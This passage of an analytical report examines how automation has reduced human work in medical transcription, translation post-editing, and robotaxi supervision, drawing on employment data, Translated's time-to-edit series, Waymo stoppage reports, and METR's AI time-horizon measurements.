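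A rough calculation shows that a little extra work by each doctor could offset the lost jobs. Employers had 57,610 fewer transcriptionists in 2025 than in 2002. If all those jobs had been full time, they would have supplied about 120 million hours of work a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2015 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* counted 642,720 employed physicians and surgeons. If each spent an extra 45 minutes on records every working day, they would make up all the lost hours. Nobody has shown that doctors took on that much, but even ten minutes a day would replace more than a fifth of those hours. The fall in transcription jobs therefore overstates the fall in human work.

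### Electronic records, outsourcing and offshoring

Speech recognition was not the only reason for the decline. The figures by employer show that different groups cut jobs at different times.

| Survey | General hospitals | Physicians' offices | Business support firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 39,140 | 34,480 | 11,890 |
| May 2008 | 36,110 | 23,960 | 13,380 |
| May 2011 | 29,200 | 20,720 | 14,840 |
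| May 2018 | 11,330 | 13,440 | 16,540 |
| May 2021 | 6,640 | 14,940 | 17,320 |
| May 2023 | 4,980 | 18,360 | 16,200 |
| May 2025 | 4,440 | 15,880 | 11,220 |

Physicians' offices accounted for most of the transcription jobs lost between 2002 and 2008. Hospitals then cut 61% of theirs between 2011 and 2018, while business support firms, which include transcription companies, kept growing until at least 2021. Those firms lost 31% of their transcriptionists between 2023 and 2025. The total number of jobs declined more smoothly than the number in hospitals because the sectors cut jobs at different times.

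Between 2011 and 2018 hospitals lost 17,870 transcription jobs, while business support firms, which include transcription companies, added only 1,700. Outsourcing within the United States can therefore account for only a small part of the fall, unless the contractors were far more productive than the hospitals. Outsourcing may have had a larger effect on pay. In 2002 transcriptionists at business support firms earned on average 4% less per hour than those in hospitals, and by 2023 they earned 34% less.

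Offshoring removes American jobs without automating them. *Medical Transcriptionists*, in the 2012 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook, noted that some health care providers had hired transcription services abroad to cut costs. The bureau expected concerns about confidentiality and data security to keep some of the work in the United States, and gave no figure for the jobs that had moved abroad.

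Electronic health records can make dictation unnecessary. A doctor who picks a diagnosis from a drop-down menu leaves no recording for anyone to transcribe. Chavis attributes the change in documentation work to both electronic records and speech recognition. Their effects are hard to separate because front-end dictation needs an electronic record to put the text in.

The steep fall after 2011 more likely happened because hospitals changed how they used speech recognition software, or replaced dictation with direct entry, than because the software suddenly became more accurate. The software that drafted the 2016 hospital notes made errors about as often as the best dictation package in the 2000 test, though this is a loose comparison because the speakers and scoring differed.

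### Scribes and freelancers

The official count also includes human scribes, who do a different job. They accompany the doctor and write the note during the visit. *Medical Transcriptionists*, a page in the Labor Department's O*NET OnLine database, lists "Medical Scribe" and "Scribe" among the occupation's job titles. Maria French, who ran a documentation company, told Roop that some hospitals cut transcriptionists and then hired scribes when record quality suffered. Such a hospital might appear in the official figures to have barely changed its staffing.

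Scribes may explain why physicians' offices employed 4,920 more people in this occupation in 2023 than in 2018. Transcriptionists typically need only a certificate, but in 2024 the most common degree subject in the occupation was biology, with 9,263 graduates, according to Data USA's *Medical transcriptionists*. Many of these graduates may be scribes gaining experience before medical school. If so, traditional transcription jobs have declined faster since 2018 than the occupation's total employment.

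AI scribes compete directly with human scribes and also remove the dictation that transcriptionists used to work from. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now cites technology that lets doctors document visits in real time as a reason fewer transcriptionists are needed. Physicians' offices cut 2,480 transcriptionist jobs between 2023 and 2025, which is consistent with AI scribes replacing people. However, employment figures do not show how many doctors use AI scribes, and ordinary dictation software could have had the same effect.

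Freelancers are harder to count. The Bureau's projections include the self-employed, and their starting figure for 2010 was 95,100 jobs, about 18,500 more than employers reported in May 2011. For 2025 the projections start from 42,000, only about 450 more than the employer survey. These gaps only roughly indicate the number of freelancers, because the two sources cover slightly different dates and use different methods. Still, self-employed transcriptionists have almost disappeared from the official figures. If those figures are right, freelance work fell much faster than employment, but some freelancers may describe themselves as editors or contractors in surveys.

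### Court reporters and live captioners

Court reporters produce word-for-word records of trials and depositions, and simultaneous captioners do similar work for television and live events. Their pay has risen much faster than transcriptionists' pay. Before adjusting for inflation, median pay for court reporters rose 52% between 2010 and 2025, from $47,700 to $72,420, about the same percentage increase as for all occupations. Median pay for transcriptionists rose 23%, from $32,900 to $40,410. The 2025 figure for court reporters includes simultaneous captioners, so it may cover a slightly different group from the 2010 figure.

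However, their numbers have fallen by 13%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 14,530 court reporters and captioners in May 2019, and Salary by Occupation's *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners Outlook & Requirements* (2026), also using official data, gives about 12,630 for May 2024. Median pay rose by almost 8% in the following year, which suggests that employers were short of qualified people and that falling demand was not the main cause of the decline.

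Legal rules give court reporters some protection that transcriptionists lack. Many states require people who report or caption in legal settings to hold a state licence or a professional certification, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Certification is optional for medical transcriptionists. Where the law requires a licensed reporter, a court cannot switch to unsupervised software just because the software makes fewer errors than it used to. If the state changed the rule, however, many courts could switch at once, even if the software had improved gradually.

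Courts are also slow to drop human checking because of the harm errors can do. A missing "not" in a witness's testimony could affect an appeal, and the lawyers may have to argue over what the witness said. Broadcasters can tolerate more mistakes in live captions, so the threshold for replacing captioners outside the courts depends more on how well software works in real time than on licensing. The official figures combine the two jobs, so they cannot show whether captioners have lost work faster than court reporters.

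### The official forecast

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects medical transcriptionist employment to decline by only 4% between 2025 and 2035, from 42,000 to 40,200. Its past forecasts for this occupation have been far too optimistic. In 2012 it projected growth from 95,100 jobs in 2010 to 100,700 in 2020, because it expected rising demand for health care to outweigh productivity gains. Employers reported 49,530 jobs in May 2020. Even with 18,500 added for the self-employed, the total would have been about a third below the forecast.

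The careers publisher Vault quotes a later forecast of a 3% decline through 2028. The number of employees has already fallen by 23% since 2018.

The latest forecast implies a loss of about 190 jobs a year, but the occupation lost about 680 a year even in the relatively flat period from 2015 to 2023. If employment keeps falling at that period's rate of 1.2% a year, about 37,000 jobs will remain in 2035, or about 29,000 at the average rate since 2002. The decline could slow if the remaining employers are those that most want a human check. But recent losses at transcription companies and technology that removes dictation altogether suggest it won't. Employment in 2035 seems more likely to be nearer 30,000 than 40,000.

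Even a much faster decline could happen without mass layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 6,200 openings a year, or about 15% of the occupation's workforce, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. If employers stopped filling those openings and people kept leaving at the same rate, the occupation would halve in under five years without any layoffs.

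## Translation: the time taken to edit machine output

The evidence on editing time in transcription comes from short experiments. Translation has a much longer record, because the Italian company Translated has spent more than a decade timing professionals as they correct machine drafts in their ordinary work. Its measure, *time to edit*, is the time a translator spends checking and correcting a passage, divided by the number of words in it. This is the supervision time from the transcription formula, expressed in seconds per word.

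### The series from 2015 to 2022

Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes over 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers using Matecat, the company's editing program. The freelancers spent about 3.5 seconds editing each word of machine translation in 2015 and 2 seconds by the end of 2022, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023). Checking a human colleague's good translation takes about one second per word. Translated uses "singularity" for the point where editing machine output takes no longer than that, though "parity" describes it better.

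A text of 1,000 words therefore took 58 minutes to edit in 2015 and 33 minutes in 2022, and would take 17 minutes at parity. Marco Trombetti, Translated's chief executive, says in The Guardian's *‘Being Human Helps’* (2026) that a translator without help produces about 3,000 words a day, or one word every 9.6 seconds in an eight-hour day. By that estimate, editing was already almost three times as fast as translating in 2015. This overstates editing's advantage, since a working day also includes research and breaks.

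Editing time fell by 1.5 seconds in seven years, or about 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, closing the remaining one-second gap would take 4.7 years, so parity would come in 2027. Translated projected 2027 or 2028, according to MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*. MultiLingual says the time fell by a little more than a tenth of a second a year, but its figures (about three seconds in 2017 and just over two in 2022) imply nearly twice that.

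Editing time can't keep falling in a straight line, because it would eventually reach zero. It might instead approach one second, with the gap above one second shrinking by the same percentage each year. The table shows both patterns fitted to the 2015 and 2022 figures.

| Year | Straight line (seconds per word) | Gap shrinking by a constant percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2017 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
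| 2022 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 2027 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2032 | below zero | 1.3 |

Both patterns fit the reported figure of about three seconds in 2017. Translated says its full data look surprisingly linear, but the two patterns differ by at most about 0.2 seconds before 2022. They diverge clearly only after that, so a figure for 2026 would help a lot in telling them apart.

### The forecast in 2026

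Translated does not appear to have published a newer series of time-to-edit figures. Its *Reducing Post-Editing Time While Getting More from Machine Translation* still calls time to edit the primary standard for translation quality, but gives no current value. Its *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* mentions a linear decline lasting over a decade, but also gives no values.

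When Translated released its latest translation model, Lara 3, in July 2026, it reported translators' approval rates instead of editing time. Its *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) describes a blind test in which three professional translators marked each output as good or bad. Lara 3 had the highest share of outputs that at least two of them approved, ahead of Google Translate, DeepL and two general-purpose models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence of progress, but an approval rate doesn't show how long the rejected sentences take to fix. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* describes a similar test of the first version of Lara, which had an approval rate of 65%, compared with 54% to 58% for its rivals.

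Trombetti still expects parity at about the date forecast in 2022. In Pulse 2.0's *Translated*, an interview given after the July release, he says the company expects its next model to reach parity, and he hopes for all major language pairs by 2027 or 2028. Nobody outside the company can check whether editing time is near the 1.1 seconds that the straight line implies. He also describes the 2027–2028 goal as AI-assisted translation that matches the quality of top translators working alone. A translator could meet that standard with a machine draft that still needed a lot of editing.

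### What the average leaves out

Translated excludes sentences that the translator did not change because it says they provide no information about editing time. This makes the forecast hard to interpret. If reading a perfect sentence takes one second per word, reading and changing one should normally take longer. A series that includes only changed sentences should therefore level off above one second per word, even if the software translates almost everything perfectly.

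Dropping the sentences that needed no editing can also hide progress. Suppose that perfect sentences take one second per word to check, slightly flawed ones take two to edit and bad ones take six. At first, 20% of sentences are perfect, 40% are slightly flawed and 40% are bad. Later, 60% are perfect, 20% are slightly flawed and 20% are bad. If all the sentences are the same length, the translator's average time falls from 3.4 seconds per word to 2.2, but the average for edited sentences stays at four.

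Phrase, another translation software company, gives a similar example in its analysis *98* and includes untouched sentences for this reason. But it counts their editing time as zero, although somebody may have spent time reading them.

Translated also removes sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, because such times suggest an interruption or unusual difficulty. That limit is close to Trombetti's speed for translating without help, so the series leaves out many cases where the draft saved no time. If the older software produced more such cases, the true improvement was larger than the published one.

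Other changes could have exaggerated the improvement. The published averages don't separate types of text, and a shift towards easier texts would lower them even if the software stayed the same. For example, if easy texts take 1.5 seconds per word and hard ones take 4, raising the share of easy texts from 20% to 80% cuts the average from 3.5 seconds to 2. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall. The series covers only six widely used languages, and the mix of languages may also have changed.

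Kirti Vashee, who works for Translated, explains in the company's *The march towards AI singularity and why it matters* that translators also used machine output only when it was useful. The data therefore provide little information about texts for which translators ignored the draft.

Translated checked two other explanations. It says that improvements to Matecat had little effect, since the time needed for perfect translations stayed stable. It also says that the quality of the finished work did not change significantly, which matters because translators could have saved time by correcting less.

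The company's error counts also give a rough idea of how long each correction takes. Machine drafts had about 50 errors per 1,000 words, and a top translator's review reduced that to about 10. At two seconds per word, the translator spends 2,000 seconds on 1,000 words. That is 1,000 seconds more than it takes to check a perfect text, or 25 seconds for each of the 40 errors removed. The true figure is probably lower, because the timings cover only sentences that needed changes, where errors are more common. It may still be well above the five seconds assumed for transcripts, since a translator has to notice the mistake and think of a better wording.

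The smooth line is also weaker evidence of smooth technical progress than it seems. Most of the early drafts came from Google's statistical system, which Google then replaced with a neural network, and from 2018 translators increasingly chose Translated's own adaptive system. Translated expected editing time to drop suddenly with each new type of model, but the average fell steadily. The company attributes this to translators upgrading at different times. Each translator's work may have suddenly become easier without a sudden drop in the average.

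An average also doesn't show which sentences no longer need an editor. If every sentence takes two seconds per word, a customer has to keep checking them all. If half take one second and half take three, the average is the same, but a customer who can tell them apart could stop checking the first half. Slator's *Does Word-Level Quality Estimation Really Improve AI Translation Post-Editing* quotes Adam Bittlingmayer, the head of ModelFront, whose customers use AI for this sorting. He doesn't expect people to ever become very efficient at editing what remains. Time to edit could therefore stop falling, or even rise, while total human time per document keeps shrinking.

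### Independent studies of post-editing

Independent researchers have not produced a comparable series, but their experiments show how much the speed of *post-editing* (correcting machine drafts) varies. In *QE4PE* (2025), 42 professionals edited translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Some of them saw highlights on words that were probably wrong. The fastest Dutch editors processed more than 300 characters a minute. At six characters per word, that is about 1.2 seconds per word, close to parity. The highlights did not reliably save time. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the translators who used them worked more slowly with them than without, some taking twice as long.

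Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in a paper for the European Association for Machine Translation's annual conference, tested both error highlights from a newer method and suggested corrections. Professional translators liked the suggestions, but neither aid made them faster or improved their work, probably because a careful editor still has to read every sentence against the original. If so, better error detection will save little time until people trust it enough to skip the unmarked sentences.

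Better drafts may help more. Alsulami, at the same conference, had four professionals edit Arabic translations of tourism texts. Most put less effort into editing drafts from a large language model than drafts from an older neural system. With only four translators, this is weak support for Translated's claim that editing time is still falling. Dorst, Nas and Zeven, by contrast, found that literary post-editors changed one in three of the machine's metaphors and considered the job more work than translating from scratch. But this was the post-editors' own judgement, and people can misjudge whether a draft saves them time, as Gaur's transcribers did.

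People also change sentences that were already acceptable. Mihalache and Varela Salinas classified 132 passages from a ChatGPT translation that 20 students had edited. About half had problems that came from ChatGPT, 21% had errors the students had introduced, and 28% were acceptable rewordings. Professionals may make fewer unnecessary changes, but even a perfect draft would take longer to edit than to read if editors reworded it to suit their taste.

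Fewer edits do not necessarily mean a better draft either. Scourneau and De Faria Pires gave students either a fairly literal machine translation or a more idiomatic one. Students with the idiomatic version seemed to make fewer changes and leave more of its errors uncorrected. Fluent output could therefore reduce editing time partly because its mistakes are harder to notice, as plausible wrong words are in medical notes.

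### Translators' jobs and pay

Demand for translators weakened long before machine drafts were close to parity with human translation. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of interpreters and translators in the United States rose steeply until around 2010, then almost stopped growing. Their pay relative to other workers peaked at about the same time.

Google released its Translate app in 2010. In a 2025 study, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. Places that adopt it quickly may differ in other ways, so they also ran placebo tests and used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects adoption but should not directly affect translators' jobs. Frey estimates that without machine translation, about 28,000 more translator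 jobs would have emerged between 2010 and 2023. The industry's revenue rose 10% between 2012 and 2021, from $33.5 billion to $37 billion, which was less than inflation.

Editing time probably can't explain this early slowdown. Someone who uses a free app to understand a foreign email doesn't pay an editor, so the raw output only has to be good enough to understand. Software could reach that standard years before its output was good enough for a publisher.

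The Financial Times reports that translators' share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and that their numbers have fallen markedly over the last five years. Even if the whole decline took place in those five years, it averaged about 4% a year, while editing time fell by about 8% a year between 2015 and 2022. Employment would have fallen faster if it had followed editing time and the amount of text had stayed the same. Employers may have had more text to translate. If the volume grows by 75%, total hours stay the same when editing time drops from 3.5 seconds per word to 2.

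Online freelancers lost work much faster. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared translators on a freelance platform with construction designers before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The translators accepted fewer translation jobs, and their earnings from them fell by 29.7% relative to the comparison group. Web developers on the platform completed more tasks and earned more after the release, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), so the decline was not platform-wide. The Financial Times cites a separate index in which new online translation projects fell by almost 50% in two years. That figure has no comparison group, so other changes in online work may explain some of the drop. On Translated's straight-line trend, editing time would have fallen by only about 21% over the same two years.

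Pay for each piece of work has also fallen abruptly. One subtitle translator told the Financial Times that an agency cut its rate from $5 per minute of video to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing. Another translator said agencies in her field had cut per-word rates by about half. The Guardian reports that German publishers typically offer €2 to €8 a page for post-editing, a quarter of the average for translating from scratch.

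A translator paid a quarter of the usual rate has to work four times as fast to earn the same per hour. That is possible if editing takes 2 seconds per word and translating takes 9.6. But Laura Radosh, a Berlin translator, told The Guardian that post-editing took her as long as translating from scratch, so at that rate her hourly pay would fall by 75%. These are individual accounts and may come from the worst-affected parts of the market, but they show how a customer can cut the price in one step, even if the draft doesn't save a particular translator that much time.

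Lower pay may in turn affect editing time. Experienced translators told the Financial Times that they were refusing post-editing work and that less skilled people were replacing them. The replacements might be slower, or they might work faster and miss more errors. Either way, a newer time-to-edit series would partly reflect the change in editors.

Translated (2022) forecast that parity would bring a tenfold increase in requests for professional translation, and reported that its practice of paying translators for machine-translated words had raised their compensation by 25% on average. If requests grew tenfold while editing time halved from two seconds per word to one, translators would have five times as many hours of work. The forecast could still come true, since parity may not have arrived yet, but online demand has so far fallen.

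The forecast also depends on customers continuing to pay someone to check the text. The Financial Times reports that more companies are starting to publish machine translations without post-editing because they are increasingly satisfied with the quality. For those texts, editing time drops from perhaps two seconds per word to zero, even if the software never reaches parity.

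## Driverless taxis: from safety driver to remote assistant

Customers can publish unedited machine translations one document at a time, but a taxi company must either keep a person behind the wheel for the whole trip or have no one there. Self-driving taxis ("robotaxis") start with a safety driver, who watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. The company then removes the driver, and the car requests help from a remote assistant in confusing situations, such as an unusual road closure. After that, each assistant may cover more and more cars.

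### Taking the driver out

A safety driver has to prevent crashes, sometimes by braking within a fraction of a second, and decide what to do in confusing situations, where the car can usually stop and wait. Remote assistants help only with the confusing situations. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, describes its system in *Advice, not control* (2026). Its remote agents answer specific requests from a car but do not watch it continuously, and the software can reject their advice. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an agent in the United States, or 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad, and the agent then needs time to look at the scene and respond. That is too slow to prevent most crashes, so the software must handle every emergency itself before the company can remove the safety driver.

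Until the safety driver is removed, better software saves no labour. In the invoice example, the clerk spent less time correcting errors as they became rarer. But a safety driver spends nearly all the time watching for errors, so one who intervenes once every 10,000 miles works the same hours as one who intervenes every 100 miles.

The table shows what happens when the driver leaves, assuming that drivers and remote assistants both cost $30 an hour.

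| Arrangement | Supervision cost per car per hour |
|---|---|
| A safety driver in every car | $30.00 |
| One remote assistant per 15 cars | $2.00 |
| One remote assistant per 43 cars | $0.70 |
| One remote assistant per 100 cars | $0.30 |

Removing the safety driver saves $28 an hour, and all later improvements together can save at most another $2. Software that improves steadily therefore produces no saving for years, then one large saving, then a series of small ones.

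Total labour costs fall by less than the table suggests. An ordinary taxi driver also cleans and refuels the car, and a robotaxi company has to pay somebody else to do that. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) mentions the depot workers who vacuum Waymo's cars and plug them in to charge.

### Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, grounded its whole fleet in autumn 2023 after a violent collision. The New York Times then reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, responded that the cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. A spokesperson added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles and that Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15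 to 20 driverless cars. If the cars averaged 12 miles an hour, sessions lasted about half a minute to a minute.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. The 64-fold difference between this and Cruise's 1.5 workers per car overstates the reduction in staff, because Cruise's figure includes all operations staff, on or off shift, while Waymo's includes only remote agents on duty. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or almost 300 full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Waymo therefore needs about one remote agent on the payroll for every ten cars, as well as mechanics, cleaners and other staff.

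Cruise's 1.5 workers per car may already have been fewer than a conventional taxi firm would employ, since a taxi that is on the road for 80 hours a week needs two full-time drivers.

A fairer comparison is with Cruise's figure of one remote assistant per 15 to 20 cars. Each Waymo agent covered two to three times as many cars as that. This is still approximate, because Waymo's 3,000 vehicles presumably include some that were charging or under repair, while Cruise may have counted only cars in service.

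Waymo's cars were giving over 400,000 rides a week, so agents were on duty for roughly 1.8 minutes per ride. The cars drove about ten miles per ride, including the distance without a passenger, which would have taken a driver 40 minutes at an average of 15 miles an hour.

### How often cars need help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff assist their vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility, a shuttle and robotaxi company, argued that its numbers could be misleading because companies measure remote help differently. Markey has since asked federal safety officials to investigate and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous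 vehicles*.

Waymo told Markey that better software had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, but it gave no figure and called the data a trade secret. It also said its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. If so, the number of requests would overstate how much help people give.

Another robotaxi company, Motional, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. The software improved at handling these obstacles, but Motional did not publish the total number of interactions, so it is unclear how much less help the cars need overall. If all other requests had stayed at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 89%. If they had tripled, perhaps because the cars were driving in harder places, it would have fallen by 68%.

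California now collects data that partly fill this gap. The state's Public Utilities Commission regulates robotaxi passenger services, and its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires companies to report "stoppage events", in which a car has stopped and cannot continue without outside help. The reports cover stops of at least 30 seconds, and companies must give more detail for those of two minutes or longer.

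*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's remote staff helped with 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about one stop every 200 miles, while Cruise's cars had a remote session every four or five miles. Differing definitions may explain much of the gap, since Cruise counted sessions that began before the car was certain to need help, and many of those may have been too short to count in California's reports.

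The rate was also 4.9 per 1,000 miles in the previous quarter, so these data show no recent improvement. Two quarters are too few to disprove Waymo's claim about the longer trend, and the driving may have become harder, which could offset improvements in the software. Waymo returned to freeways during the summer, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes its cars encountering situations in new cities that they have no script for.

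The need for help per ride rose by about a fifth between the two quarters. Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of the miles had no rider on board. Empty cars can also get stuck, so a company that sends out its cars before it has enough customers needs more supervision per ride.

Remote help can also introduce errors. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The software is supposed to reject unsafe advice, but in this case it did not.

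### Disengagement reports

Before these stoppage data existed, people often judged progress by California's *disengagement* reports. Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars in the state have had to report annually on the times safety drivers took control because of a technical failure or other concern. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, reports more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

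The number of disengagements gives some indication of how often the software fails, but little indication of how much supervision it needs. A safety driver is in the car for the whole trip, whether there are ten disengagements or none. Once the driver is gone, the car can request remote help many times a day without adding to the number of disengagements.

The reports also leave out driving under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times the test mileage of all companies in the previous reporting year. As a company's software matures, the reports therefore cover a smaller share of its driving. The remaining tests may involve new vehicles or unfamiliar areas, so a company's disengagement rate could get worse while its commercial service improves. Translated's editing times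 have a similar problem, because they exclude sentences that needed no changes.

The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. It has proposed replacing them with other measures, including how often driverless cars become immobilised and how often test cars brake hard.

### When many cars need help at once

The number of cars one assistant can cover depends on fleet size as well as software quality. Suppose each car needs help 3% of the time, the middle of Cruise's range. A company with 20 cars and one assistant will have at least two cars needing help at the same moment about 12% of the time. A company with 1,000 cars and equally good software can keep the risk of a queue at about the same level with 36 assistants, or one per 28 cars, because the share of cars needing help at once varies less in a larger fleet.

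This calculation assumes that cars get into difficulty independently, which isn't always true. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request an agent's confirmation before crossing. According to iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a "concentrated spike".

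In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reported that from about 5 p.m. agents took longer than usual to answer, and some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo vehicles that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though some of these had other causes. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, and its emergency services reported three events in which self-driving cars directly affected the fire department's response, as well as long waits and slow responses for 911 dispatchers.

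A company can prepare for such days by keeping more agents on duty than it normally needs or by reducing the number of requests. Waymo has since added a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available cars if necessary. Because a company still has to staff for bad days, the average number of cars per agent may rise more slowly than the software improves.

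### Permits and the spread from city to city

Even with good enough software and enough remote staff, a company can't remove its drivers while the law requires them. California issues separate permits for service with and without a safety driver, and for free pilot rides and paid ones. Cruise received the state's first permit for driverless pilot rides in June 2021 and the first for paid driverless rides a year later. Yet driverless passenger services in California averaged less than 10,000 miles a quarter until late 2022. The total then rose to more than 672,000 miles in June to August 2023 and more than 2 million in March to May 2024. It grew even in the quarter when Cruise grounded its fleet, so one company's sudden withdrawal isn't visible in the state total.

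Waymo's later expansions also needed approval. CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* lists approvals for Waymo in March 2024 and May 2025, and CPUC (2026) issued its decision on a further expansion on August 14, 2026. With the latest expansion, the area covered by Waymo's filings grew from five counties to 18, according to Hubbard, though Waymo said it would open the new territory gradually. The table shows Waymo's monthly trips in California, from regulatory data compiled by the website Platform Aeronaut and, for September 2026, by Hubbard.

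| Month | Trips |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 72,595 |
| June 2024 | 188,847 |
| December 2024 | 541,378 |
| June 2025 | 583,262 |
| December 2025 | 1,257,187 |
| June 2026 | at least 1,348,926 |
| September 2026 | 1,528,823 |

Trips grew 17-fold between December 2023 and December 2025. The largest monthly increase was 56%, in May 2024, two months after regulators approved an expansion. Growth was fast but much less sudden than the permits, because Waymo still had to add cars and attract passengers. The low figure for June 2025 coincided with protests in Los Angeles that reduced ridership.

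Driverless taxis are spreading nationally through many such local steps, much as telephone companies switched to automatic exchanges city by city. Waymo served six cities in February 2026. On September 1, it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Existing services also grow in steps. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion in October that took less than a week. Waymo still employs drivers to test its technology, so some of its cars can have a person behind the wheel while others carry passengers without one.

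Regulators can also reverse a step. In November 2026 California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, so most areas were unaffected (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). An earlier freeway pause, which ended in July, suggests the likely effect. Waymo's weekly trips in California fell from about 330,000 in April to 288,000 in July and August, then recovered to 357,000 in September. Hubbard suggests that the pause may explain the dip. Even a complete halt to freeway rides seems to have reduced total trips by only about 13%.

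Waymo's fleet grew from 3,000 vehicles in February to about 4,000 in October 2026. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, and Stumpf gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer figure for its remote staff. At February's ratio, it would need about 93 agents on duty for 4,000 cars and 467 for 20,000. Even if each agent could cover twice as many cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 233 agents, more than three times as many as in February.

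## Tests of AI on software and office tasks

Anyone can give a language model a task and score the result, whereas robotaxi companies rarely publish how often their software needs help. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and MIT's FutureTech group have both tested language models on a large scale. METR mainly uses software tasks, while FutureTech uses office tasks from most parts of the economy. Both plot a model's chance of success against the time a person needs for the same task, which gives a *success-duration curve*. On METR's tasks, success falls steeply as the tasks get longer. On MIT's tasks it falls only slightly, and Mertens and colleagues take this as evidence that AI automation will be gradual.

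### METR's time horizons

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and Nguyen and Fithian explain its steps in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR writes instructions for a task, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, and a program that scores the result as a success or failure. Software engineers then make timed attempts at the task, typically about four in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the length of the task, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

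The AI system attempts each task several times without help. METR fits a curve to the results for all tasks, and the system's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the AI takes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, gives these estimates for some well-known models.

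| Model | Released | Time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

From 2019 to 2025 the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth has been faster recently, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to 27 hours took almost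 five doublings in 21 months, or one every 4.4 months. This is a little slower than METR's rate, but the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

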